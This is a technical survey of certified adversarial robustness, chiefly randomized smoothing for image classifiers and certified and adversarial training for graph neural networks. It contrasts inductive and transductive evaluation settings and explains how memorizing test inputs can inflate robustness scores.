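# Transductive and Inductive Settings in Certified Adversarial Robustness

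## Certificates, and what each side knows when

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter a machine-learning model's prediction. Researchers began to look for such proofs because image classifiers that do well on ordinary test images often fail on images that someone has deliberately altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, and whoever chooses it is the adversary.

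The meaning of a certificate, or of a score computed from many certificates, depends on who knew the test inputs and when. In the inductive setting, the developer fixes the model and the certification rule before any test input arrives, and both must work on new inputs. In the transductive setting, the learner or certifier may use the unlabeled test inputs and has to do well only on those inputs. The same score on the same test images can therefore support different conclusions in the two settings.

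### What a certificate proves

Most defenses against adversarial perturbations come with no proof that they work. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls these defenses empirical, meaning that they withstand the attacks tried on them. The most successful one is adversarial training, which generates perturbed images during training and adds them to the training set. An empirical defense may still fail against a better attack, and many have. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every perturbation in a stated set.

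For images, the set is usually a ball around the input. Let x be the input and δ the perturbation. The size of δ is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A pointwise certificate at x with radius R is a proof that the classifier returns the same class at x + δ for every δ with norm less than R. The certified radius at x is the largest R for which the method gives such a proof. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an adversary limited to a norm of 1.0 could change one pixel from 0 to 1, or change a hundred pixels by 0.1 each.

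A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction is stable within a given radius, but the prediction may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited certified radius at every image, including images of dogs. A small certified radius also does not prove that an attack exists. The certification methods that scale best are conservative. They either prove that no harmful perturbation exists or issue no certificate, and they sometimes issue none where the classifier is robust.

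Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least r. Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 400 of those 700 have a certified radius of 0.5 or more. Its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 40 percent, and no adversary using perturbations smaller than 0.5 can push its accuracy on these images below that level. Researchers usually plot certified accuracy against r, and the curve never rises as r increases.

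### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for any classifier, however large its network. It turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, where g(x) is the class f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise is added to x. The noise is drawn independently for each pixel, with a standard deviation σ that the developer chooses. A larger σ makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy, because the noise obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' definition uses the same σ for every x, which matters when someone wants to choose σ separately for each input.

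The proof goes as follows. Suppose that f returns class A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. The adversary shifts x by δ, and the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Nothing is known about f except p, so the proof has to cover the f for which this shift does the most damage. An argument like that of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best test between two statistical hypotheses, shows that this worst f is linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For it, the share of class A after the shift is

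Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Class A keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, which happens exactly when the expression inside the outer brackets is positive. That gives the certified radius:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the share of the runner-up class. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives the simple formula. They also prove that the radius is tight, meaning that someone who knows only these two shares about f cannot certify a larger ball.

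In practice p is unknown, since nobody can compute exactly how a neural network responds to every possible draw of noise. The certification procedure therefore estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of x (100 in the original experiments), run f on them, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw a large number of fresh copies (100,000) and count how often f returns the candidate.
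3. Compute from this count a lower confidence bound on p, with an agreed failure probability α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

In the most favorable outcome, all n = 100,000 copies agree. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p at which that probability equals α. With α = 0.001, the bound is α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The inverse normal function at this value is about 3.81, so the certified radius is about 3.81σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

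No input can have a larger certified radius under these settings, even if f returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is unlimited. Because of this ceiling, the certified-accuracy curve of a smoothed classifier drops abruptly to zero at some radius. Extra samples raise the ceiling only slightly, to about 4.35σ for a million copies in full agreement. Disagreement among the copies reduces the radius far more than a shortage of them does. If 99,000 of the 100,000 agree, the bound falls to about 0.989 and the radius to about 2.29σ.

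The failure probability applies to each input separately. With α = 0.001 and a test set of 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be false on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore report "approximate" certified accuracy, and find that the correction for these errors is negligible when α is small.

A certification method is sound if every certificate it issues is true of the deployed classifier, apart from a stated failure probability. Smoothing complicates this because the certificate applies to g, an ideal majority vote, which a running system can only estimate from a limited number of noisy copies. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is close, so an adversary who stays just inside the certified ball can force frequent abstentions by pushing the vote near one half, even though g's output stays the same.

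An evaluator normally centers the certified ball at the clean test image x. A deployed system has no access to x and must center the ball at the image it receives, x′, which an adversary may already have perturbed. For a single fixed g, this difference does no harm, because if the certified radius at either image exceeds the distance between them, g assigns both the same class. This argument requires g to be the same function at x and x′.

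### Induction and transduction

The terms "inductive" and "transductive" come from statistical learning theory, where they had no connection with adversaries. Vapnik (2006), in *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, describes two problems that start from the same labeled training data. The first is to find a function, within an admissible set, whose expected loss is close to the smallest possible. The second is to label k given test inputs with as few errors as possible. In the mid-1990s Vapnik began to call the first problem inductive inference and the second transductive inference.

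Induction derives a general rule from the training cases, then applies it to the case at hand. Transduction goes directly from the training cases to the case at hand. Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston argue in *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions* that this is attractive because estimating a function means estimating its value at every point of a continuous space. Someone who needs only a few dozen values but estimates the whole function is solving a more general problem than necessary with the same limited data.

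Current theory keeps this distinction. In *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications*, Yang (2026) gives the learner every input in a fixed collection and the labels of a randomly chosen subset. The remaining inputs form the test set, and the learner's score is its average loss on them. The randomness is in the split, and the score does not depend on inputs outside the collection. An inductive learner instead trains on independent draws from an unknown distribution and must keep its loss low on future draws from it.

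A method is inductive if the developer completed the model and the certification rule before the test inputs came in, even if the method examines each input before answering. Randomized smoothing, for example, draws noisy copies of the image it certifies, but the developer has already fixed f, σ, α and the number of samples, and the same procedure applies to any image. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998, online 2013) make a similar observation about their own method, which labels one new point at a time. They note that a procedure that can do this for any point implicitly describes a general rule.

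### The order of moves

An adversary complicates the distinction because each test input now has a clean version and a perturbed one, and the defender may have either. The adversary can change the input after training, which is called an evasion attack, or change the training data, which is called a poisoning attack. The certificates described above protect against evasion. Evasion attacks fall into four cases, depending on what the defender knows at the time of the attack.

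| Case | Order of moves | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen inputs | The defender fixes the model. Test inputs then arrive, and the adversary perturbs them. | A phone app identifies plants in photographs that nobody has taken yet. |
| Perturbed batch | The adversary perturbs the test inputs. The defender then receives them together, may learn from them, and labels them. | A mail provider updates its spam filter on the night's messages before sorting them. |
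| Known clean inputs | The defender trains with the clean, unlabeled test inputs at hand. The adversary then perturbs them. | A social network classifies its existing accounts, and fraudsters later add links between them. |
| Known inputs and labels | The defender has the clean test inputs and the right answers. The adversary then perturbs the inputs. | A picture agency looks for altered copies of photographs in its own tagged catalog. |

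The classical case is that of unseen inputs, and its usual measure is the robust risk. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, define this as the probability that, on a fresh labeled example, an adversary can find a permitted perturbation that makes the fixed model give the wrong label.

The transductive setting starts with a labeled training set and a separate test set, both drawn from an underlying distribution. The adversary knows both sets, including all the labels, as well as the distribution and how the learner works. It replaces every test input with a permitted perturbation. The learner receives the training set and the perturbed test inputs only after this step, and must label the entire batch. Its risk is the expected share of wrong labels under the worst perturbation. The setting is motivated by the many systems that process their inputs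 in batches.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe the same order of moves as a one-round game. The defender may first train a base model. The attacker then perturbs the test batch, the defender learns an updated model from it, and a referee scores the updated model on the perturbed batch. The attacker knows the full updating method but not its random numbers, such as the starting weights, because the defender draws these after the attack. Moving last gives the defender an advantage but also carries a risk, because the attacker has supplied part of the data from which the model learns. An attack on a test batch therefore aims at evasion but can work like poisoning. Montasser and colleagues also consider an attacker who perturbs the original training inputs but leaves their labels intact, which is ordinary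 poisoning.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) observes that a defender can use any inductive defense in the transductive setting by ignoring the test inputs during training, and that the results are no worse than in the inductive setting.

In research on graphs, the clean test inputs are usually known during training. A typical data set is a network of scientific papers that cite one another, with topic labels for some papers, and the task is to predict the missing topics. A graph neural network, which classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbors, trains on the whole network, including the unlabeled test nodes. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) study an adversary who inserts or deletes edges after training, within a budget for the whole graph or for each node's neighborhood. They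 note that this is strictly an inductive problem, because the model has not seen the altered graph before test time. But only the adversary's changes are new, so a defender who has memorized the clean graph already knows a lot about the altered one.

Apart from catalogs and the like, the case where the defender knows the labels matters because it describes ordinary research practice, even though someone who has the labels hardly needs a classifier. Researchers have the images and labels of a public benchmark throughout a project, and any setting they choose by its score on them depends on the labels.

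The literature uses "transductive" for two settings. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the defender learns from a test batch that the adversary has already perturbed, and never sees the clean version of any input in it. In Gosch and colleagues' setting, the defender trains on a graph with all the clean test nodes before the adversary acts. A claim that something is possible "in the transductive setting" is hard to assess without knowing which order of moves its author assumed.

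### Training on the test inputs and certifying with them

Defenders may use the test inputs for different purposes, one of which is training. Gosch and colleagues describe self-training, a common technique on graphs. A first model learns from the labeled nodes and predicts labels for the unlabeled ones. A second model then trains on all the nodes, using the predictions in place of the missing labels. The test nodes therefore influence the final model even though their true labels remain hidden.

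This need not make any certificate false. The radius formula for smoothing assumes nothing about f, including how it was trained, so it still holds for a network trained on the test images. However, certified accuracy on those images becomes doubtful evidence of performance on new ones. A more serious problem arises if training happens after the attack, because each perturbation of the batch may then produce a different f. A certificate for the f trained on the clean batch does not cover the f trained on a perturbed one.

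The other purpose is to set up the certification. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, almost all of it spent running the network on noisy copies. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, therefore choose the number of copies separately for each input. They use a small pilot sample to get a rough interval for p, then look up in a precomputed table the smallest number of copies that keeps the expected loss of radius, relative to a full run of 100,000, below a chosen limit. The network and noise level are fixed, so g is the same function at every input and only the precision of the estimate varies.

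Their algorithm includes the pilot copies in the final count, even though the pilot helped decide how large that count should be. This threatens soundness, because the standard confidence bound assumes that the sample size was chosen without regard to the data in the sample. Drawing fresh copies for the final count, as the original two-stage procedure does, would fix the problem with modestly more sampling. Choosing a noise level for each input has a more fundamental effect than choosing a sample size, because σ is part of the definition of g, not just of how g is estimated.

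## What a certified score on a fixed test set says about unseen inputs

A certified accuracy of 40 percent can support three different claims, even when one smoothed classifier g handles every input and all its certificates are true. The pointwise claim is that g's prediction for a particular image stays the same under every perturbation smaller than R. The test-set claim is that g correctly labels 400 of the 1,000 test images with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The population claim is that g will do the same for about 40 percent of future images from the same source.

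A certificate proves the pointwise claim, and counting certificates gives the test-set claim. The population claim needs a further argument, because the test set is only a sample. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) treat ordinary test accuracy as an average over a finite sample that approximates an expected value over a distribution. They add that MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is an unbiased sample only of the handwriting of American employees and high school students.

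In the transductive setting, a claim about the test set is enough, because the goal is a low average loss on the given test inputs. Yang points out that an error bound can have the same form in the transductive and inductive settings but rest on a different probability model in each, because only the inductive setting involves new draws from a population.

### A classifier that memorizes the test set

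An extreme case distinguishes the population claim from the other two. If D is the smallest distance between any two of n labeled test images, then balls of radius D/2 around the images do not overlap, by the triangle inequality. A lookup classifier can therefore assign every input inside a ball the label of the image at its center, and assign "cat" to every other input.

This classifier gives the right label throughout a ball of radius D/2 around each test image, so its certified accuracy is 100 percent at every radius up to D/2, and every certificate is true. A new photograph will almost certainly fall outside all the balls, where the classifier always answers "cat". If the population contains ten equally common classes, it is right about 10 percent of the time on new photographs.

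Randomized smoothing does not prevent this, because its radius formula holds for any base classifier. The construction needs only a small change to account for the noisy copies of an image, which lie far from the original. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14. If D is 5, the noisy copies fall well outside a ball of radius 2.5.

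Suppose the base classifier instead returns the label of the nearest stored image. A noisy copy of one image is closer to another only if the noise moves it more than halfway along the line between them. The probability of this is at most Φ(−D/(2σ)) = Φ(−10), which is less than 10⁻²³. Even with 10,000 stored images, all 100,000 noisy copies will practically always agree, and the procedure will return its maximum radius of 0.95 at every test image. The smoothed classifier gets a certified accuracy of 100 percent at that radius, and the certificates are sound. For a new image, it returns the label of the stored image with the most similar pixels, but pixel similarity is a poor guide to what a photograph contains.

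A lookup table with a guaranteed tolerance is close to what a picture agency needs to find altered copies of its own photographs, because the agency needs only the test-set claim. Reading the same 100 percent score as a forecast of how a phone app will perform on unseen inputs is a mistake, even though the certificates are valid.

### The margin of error for an unused test set

The step to the population is legitimate if the developer fixed the classifier without using the test set, and if the test images are independent draws from the population. Choose a radius r. Score each image 1 if the classifier labels it correctly with a certified radius of at least r, and 0 otherwise. The average score ĉ is the certified accuracy on the test set, and its expected value c is the certified accuracy in the population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities with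 a limited range, gives

P(|ĉ − c| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin at 95 percent confidence:

t = √(ln 40 / (2n)).

The margin is 6.1 percentage points for n = 500 and 1.4 points for n = 10,000. Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images but only 500 images from ImageNet. Their best-known ImageNet result is a certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5. If those 500 images had not been used to make any choices, the population value would lie between about 43 and 55 percent. A difference of two or three points between two methods, each tested on its own sample of 500 images, would be too small to interpret.

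Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that the scores are only 0 or 1. An interval based on the binomial distribution would be narrower, about 4.4 points either way when certified accuracy is 49 percent. But the Hoeffding margin also holds at all radii simultaneously. The certified-accuracy curve is essentially one minus an empirical distribution function, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest error on such a curve by the same expression. With 500 images, the whole curve is therefore within 6.1 points of the population curve at 95 percent confidence.

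Most people want to know how often the classifier stays correct under the worst permitted perturbation, and even the population value of certified accuracy is only a lower bound on this rate. Mu and Lim explain that it is a lower bound because a certificate is a sufficient condition for robustness, and that accuracy under attack is an upper bound because a failed attack does not rule out a successful one. They report that the gap between the two bounds is often substantial. A larger test set reduces the statistical margin but does not close this gap.

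### What goes wrong after tuning or training on the test set

Hoeffding's inequality requires the classifier's scores on the test images to be independent draws with mean c. This condition fails if the developer used those images to build the classifier, because the classifier then depends on them. The lookup classifier, for example, scores 100 percent on the test set and about 10 percent in the population. If the inequality applied, a gap this large on 10,000 images would have probability below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, but the construction produces it every time.

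Tuning on the test set also inflates the score, but less. A common example is choosing the best of several noise levels after seeing the results. Suppose a developer tries 100 classifiers, each with a true certified accuracy of 40 percent, on the same 500 images. Each score would vary by chance around 40 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the classifiers' errors were unrelated, the best of the 100 would score around 45 percent, and the developer would report an improvement that does not exist. In practice, classifiers tend to succeed and fail on the same images, which makes the inflation smaller.

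If the developer wrote down all k candidates before seeing any results, a union bound corrects the margin. The probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, so dividing the 0.05 equally among the candidates gives a margin of √(ln(40k) / (2n)). This margin grows slowly with k. Going from one candidate to a thousand raises it from 6.1 to 10.3 points for 500 images, and from 1.4 to 2.3 points for 10,000.

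This correction doesn't work when each result influenced what the developer tried next, because nobody can list in advance the classifiers that might have resulted. It also doesn't help when training used the test images, because the candidates then include every network that training could have produced. The simplest remedy is a second test set that nobody has used.

### False certificates, one at a time and all at once

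The margins above come from the choice of test images. Randomized smoothing adds error from its own sampling. At α = 0.001, an average of up to 10 in 10,000 certificates can be false, with no indication of which ones.

A claim about the population must account for both errors. The probability that a fresh image receives a certificate with the right label and a radius of at least r exceeds the true robust share by at most the probability of a false certificate, so ĉ − t − α is a valid lower limit on that share. For 500 images and α = 0.001, the developer subtracts 6.1 points for the choice of images and only 0.1 for false certificates, the error that gets more attention in the definition of a smoothing certificate.

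A claim that *all* the certificates on a list are true is much stronger. If 10,000 certificates failed independently, each with probability exactly 0.001, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. To claim with 95 percent confidence that all are true, the developer can again use a union bound, which doesn't require independence, and run each certification at α = 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005.

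The stricter α needed for the simultaneous claim reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 noisy copies in full agreement, the maximum radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.67σ, or from 0.95 to 0.92 when σ = 0.25. When 1,000 of the copies disagree, the radius shrinks by less than 1 percent. The simultaneous claim is therefore practical for a paper that needs it, for example because its readers will act on individual certificates. However, the stricter α does not reduce the population margin.

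The figure of 10 false certificates is also an upper limit because an overestimate of p does not always make a certificate false. It makes the reported radius too large for the worst possible base classifier, but the actual base classifier is usually less fragile. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in which g returns the same class everywhere, but their formula certifies only a tiny radius at one point. An overestimate of p at that point would still yield a true certificate.

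### Certificates computed on images that may already be perturbed

A deployed system has to center its certificate at the image x′ it receives, not at the clean image x. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) use this fact to argue against certificates as a security measure.

They argue that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, which need not be an adversarial example. If x′ is itself a successful attack, the nearest change of class may lead back to the correct label. Clean and attacked inputs can both have certificates, so having one does not show whether anyone has tampered with the image. They give the example of a constant classifier, such as one that labels every image "cat", which gets a certificate for every input even though most of its labels are wrong. They conclude that certified guarantees may offer more "security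 theater" than security, and that the only reliable information a user can act on is the absence of a certificate.

When the adversary has a known limit, a certificate at the perturbed image x′ can also cover the clean image x. If the adversary can move an image by at most ε, and the system certifies a radius larger than ε at x′, then x lies inside the certified ball and gets the same label. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and the system certifies "stop sign" with a radius of 0.8, it would have labeled the clean image "stop sign" too. A successful attack can carry a certificate only if the adversary moved the image by at least the certified radius.

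Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction stays constant against an adversary limited in this way, but object that it may still be wrong and that the input may still have been attacked. Both points are true, but neither undermines the guarantee. An attack that leaves the prediction unchanged has failed, and a mistake that g also makes on the clean image is an ordinary error, which certificates are not meant to rule out. The absence of a certificate is also weaker evidence than they suggest, because conservative methods fail to certify many clean inputs at which the classifier is robust.

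The practical rule is to accept a prediction if R exceeds ε and abstain otherwise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes this as the standard use of a certificate, but adds that the ball around the received input must contain every clean input from which the adversary could have started. With an ℓ2 limit, this is a ball of the same size, because distance is symmetric. But if the adversary may insert words into a text, the defender has to certify the received text against deletions.

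Under this rule, certified accuracy at radius ε does not measure the share of inputs that the system will accept during an attack. A clean image with a certified radius of 0.7 keeps its label when an adversary moves it by 0.5, but the radius at the new position may be only 0.2, and the system then abstains. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result implying that the smoothing radius falls by no more than the distance moved. A clean image therefore needs a radius above 2ε to guarantee that a radius above ε remains after a move of up to ε. For an adversary limited to 0.5, the relevant score is certified accuracy at 1.0, apart from small sampling errors. On ImageNet, the best noise level Cohen and colleagues report for radius 1.0 gives 37 percent, compared with 49 percent at 0.5 with a different noise level.

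The stronger argument in *Position* concerns adversaries who do not respect the limit. A certificate for one measure of size can mean little for another. Cullen and colleagues convert an ℓ2 radius of R on d-dimensional inputs into a guarantee against changes of up to R/√d in every pixel value. An ordinary ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 values. Changing each value by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, three times the radius of 0.5 in the headline result. The certificate therefore does not cover this change, even though nobody would notice it.

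Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can read the certified radii knows where not to search, and they recommend showing radii only to people with trusted access to the model. This precaution is sensible, but it concerns how quickly an attacker finds an adversarial example outside the certified ball. The guarantee inside the ball holds even if the attacker knows the radius. They answer the objection that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement by saying that users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other defenses. They offer no measurements to support this prediction.

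### Guarantees that hold on average

Computing a pointwise certificate for every incoming image takes a lot of computation, so Zargarbashi and colleagues propose controlling errors in the population directly. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certificate at test time with an approval rule that needs little computation. Its guarantee limits the false-approval rate, which is the share of all inputs that the rule approves even though the adversary has changed their predicted class. The developer chooses this limit, β, which is 5 percent in most of the experiments. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the guarantee marginal because it averages over inputs.

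The developer prepares the rule for a given radius r as follows:

1. Collect n unlabeled inputs that the model did not train on, typically 200 to 500.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each of them and mark those that it does not certify at radius r.
3. Add noise to each input once, and record the score that the base classifier gives to the predicted class.
4. Find the lowest threshold at which only a few of the marked inputs score above it.

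At test time, the system adds noise to the received input once and approves the prediction if its score exceeds the threshold.

Only marked inputs matter in the last step because a sound certificate at the clean input already excludes a change of class within r. If k marked inputs score above the threshold, the condition is

(1 + k)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

The right side is smaller than β because calibration uses clean inputs, while the rule must also work on perturbed ones. Moving an input by r can raise its probability of approval from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ), by the same argument that gives the smoothing radius. The stricter limit compensates for this increase. With β = 0.05, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the limit is 1.6 percent, so at most 7 of 500 marked inputs may pass. At r = 0.5, the limit is 0.41 percent, and the developer needs at least 244 calibration inputs before the rule can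 approve anything.

The 5 percent here is an average over the population, whereas the 0.001 in a smoothing certificate is the probability that the procedure may fail on any given image each time it is run with fresh noise. ProxC may fail on a particular image almost every time, as long as such images are rare in the population. The average therefore gives little protection to someone who has one of these images, or against an adversary who can seek them out.

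The method also depends on the separation between induction and transduction. The calibration inputs and the clean version of each future input must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore require calibration data from outside the training set. If the model had memorized the calibration inputs, the full certificate would succeed on all of them and step 2 would mark none. The condition would then hold at the lowest threshold, and the rule would approve nearly everything, including fragile predictions on new inputs. The guarantee would also break if the kind of images that arrive changed, and the developer would have to recalibrate.

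The measured reduction in computation is large at small radii. For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues give the full certificate 2,000 runs of the network per image, 50 to find the label and 1,950 to certify it. ProxC needs 51 runs, 50 of them for the label, so the full certificate takes 39 times as many. The system can also run the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects an image, which recovers the lost approvals but eliminates most of the reduction.

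| Radius | Certified accuracy, full certificate | Certified accuracy, ProxC alone | False approvals, ProxC | Speedup with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% | 2.4 times |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% | 1.9 times |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% | 1.3 times |

At radius 0.75, the rule approved no images, while the full certificate still gave 41.1 percent. Heavier calibration, with 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input, extends the rule's range. With a larger network, it raised the share of images approved at radius 0.5 from 37.5 to 49.8 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for the full certificate.

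At radius 0.14, the fallback system approves 72.4 percent of images, while the full certificate alone approves 70.1 percent. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is the rate of false approvals. An approval counts as false if the full certificate does not support it, so some of these predictions may still be robust. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this directly by attacking CIFAR-10 inputs, and the average false-approval rate stayed below 2 percent at every radius.

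Results differ widely between classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, false approvals made up 2.8 percent of all images. But the rule approved only 23 percent of cat images, and 12 percent of those approvals were false. The share of approvals that were false was similar for deer and below 4 percent for ships. β limits false approvals as a share of all inputs, so it does not bound the error rate among approved inputs, which is what a user who sees an approval would want to know. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each class, which requires more calibration data. They recommend the method where an occasional error is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should get the full certificate.

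## When the defender knows the clean test inputs before the attack

Node classification is the task of predicting labels for the nodes of a graph. Its standard protocol gives the learner the clean test nodes without their labels. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for graph neural networks, and all eight use this protocol. They argue that it makes robustness against later attacks trivial, because a defender can remember the clean graph.

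### The memorization argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The learner sees the clean graph during training, with every test node and edge.
2. After training, only the adversary changes the graph.
3. The score counts errors on the test nodes of this graph and nothing else.
4. The defender may store the training graph and use it at test time.

Any graph neural network f can be converted into a model f̃ that replaces the graph received at test time with the stored one before applying f. If a paper had three citations during training and has seven at test time, f̃ ignores the four new ones.

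Let L(f) be the error of f on the test nodes of the clean graph, and L_adv(f) its error under the worst permitted change. Gosch and colleagues' first proposition is that

L(f) = L(f̃) = L_adv(f̃).

The first equality holds because f and f̃ make the same predictions on the clean graph, and the second because f̃ makes those predictions on every other graph too. Therefore f̃ is perfectly robust and as accurate as f on the clean graph.

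Their other proposition concerns adversarial training, which looks for the parameters with the lowest error under attack. If f has the lowest clean error that any parameters can achieve, and the adversary may leave the graph unchanged, then no parameters give a lower error under attack than f̃ has. This is because an adversary who may do nothing can always cause at least the clean error, so L_adv is at least L for every model. No model's error under attack can therefore be below the lowest clean error, and f̃'s error under attack equals it.

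This proposition shows that under this protocol the robust problem is no harder than the ordinary one. It does not give the defender a practical method, because without the test labels the defender cannot check which parameters minimize the clean test error.

The argument also applies to certificates. Randomized smoothing for graphs deletes and inserts edges at random and takes a majority vote over the base classifier's predictions. If the base classifier is f̃, it makes the same prediction on every noisy copy of the graph, so the procedure returns the largest radius it can. Every certificate is true, as with the lookup classifier for images.

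Some defenders should work from a stored copy of the clean data and ignore later changes. For example, a social network loses nothing this way if it wants to label a fixed set of accounts and knows that every later link is fraudulent. Gosch and colleagues object that robustness against later changes matters mainly where the data also change for legitimate reasons. In that case, a defender who ignores all changes cannot use genuine new links.

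### Why new nodes break the argument

In the inductive version, the test graph contains nodes that did not exist during training, and the score is the expected error over the graphs that might arise. Premise 1 then fails. When a new paper arrives with seven citations, the defender has no record of which are genuine, and substituting the old graph would remove the paper. Neither proposition holds, because no single stored graph contains the right edges for every possible new node.

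Even when the graph grows after training, a defender who remembers the earlier graph can restore every edge between two old nodes. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) takes this into account. It trains on a subgraph, validates on a larger one and tests on the full graph. Its attack changes only edges with at least one end at a node under attack, partly because a defender could easily undo changes between two training nodes. An inductive protocol that lets the adversary use its budget on edges between old nodes can therefore still reward some memorization.

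### Experiments with known and new nodes

No earlier method literally stored the graph, so Gosch and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training leads to the same result. They began with a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard model that repeatedly averages each node's features with those of its neighbors. On Cora, most of the robustness earlier work credited to adversarial training came from self-training. Adversarial training without self-training sometimes reduced robustness. Gosch and colleagues attribute the gain from self-training to leakage, because self-training gives the test nodes provisional labels from a model that has seen the clean graph.

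They then trained a more flexible model called GPRGNN. It computes class scores from each node's own features and uses learned weights to combine them with the scores of nodes up to ten steps away. If all the weight falls on the node itself, GPRGNN becomes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that ignores edges. During training, the adversary could change as many edges as the graph contained. This led GPRGNN to behave like an MLP and memorize the provisional label for each node's features.

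Changing the edges does not affect an MLP's predictions, but an MLP normally loses accuracy because it cannot use the edges. Here it lost almost no accuracy because the provisional labels already reflected the clean edges. PR-BCD, an attack that uses gradients to choose the most damaging edges, changed up to 100 percent of the edges in Cora, and accuracy fell only from 82.0 to 81.4 percent.

For the inductive experiments, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them only for evaluation. The next table gives the accuracy of GPRGNN with both self-training and adversarial training, before and after PR-BCD changed up to 25 percent of the edges.

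| Data set | Known test nodes, clean | Known test nodes, attacked | New test nodes, clean | New test nodes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | 81.8% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 69.0% |
| Citeseer | 71.8% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 64.3% |

The attack lowers accuracy by at most 0.4 points on known nodes and by 8 to 14 points on new ones. The protocol does not explain the whole difference, because the training adversary could change 100 percent of the edges in the experiments with known nodes and only 20 percent in those with new nodes. A model trained inductively against the stronger adversary might also learn to ignore edges and become almost immune to the attack. But it would then have to classify new nodes from their features alone, which would probably lower its clean accuracy, a drop that the transductive protocol does not reveal.

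The inductive results are still an improvement. On new Cora nodes, a GCN with standard training falls to 44.1 percent accuracy under the same attack, 22 points below the adversarially trained GPRGNN.

They also make it harder to attribute the gains from self-training to leakage. On new Cora nodes under attack, GPRGNN's accuracy is 52.0 percent with standard training, 60.8 percent with self-training alone and 66.3 percent with both self-training and adversarial training. For the GCN, self-training raises accuracy from 44.1 to 48.7 percent, and adversarial training adds only another 0.4 points. Self-training never uses the test nodes in these experiments, so its benefit can't come from leakage. Some of its benefit in the transductive experiments may therefore be real too.

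### Certificates and attacks under the inductive protocol

Running stronger attacks, the usual check against inflated robustness scores, does not expose memorization, because no attack on the edges can affect a model that restores the clean graph. Testing on new nodes does expose it, and stronger attacks are informative there. The attack in *EvA* starts with random sets of edge changes, keeps the sets that reduce accuracy most, recombines them, and randomly alters a few entries before the next round. It needs no gradients, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that it reduces accuracy by about 11 percent more on average than the best earlier attack. The table's figures for new nodes come from PR-BCD, so they probably overestimate worst-case accuracy.

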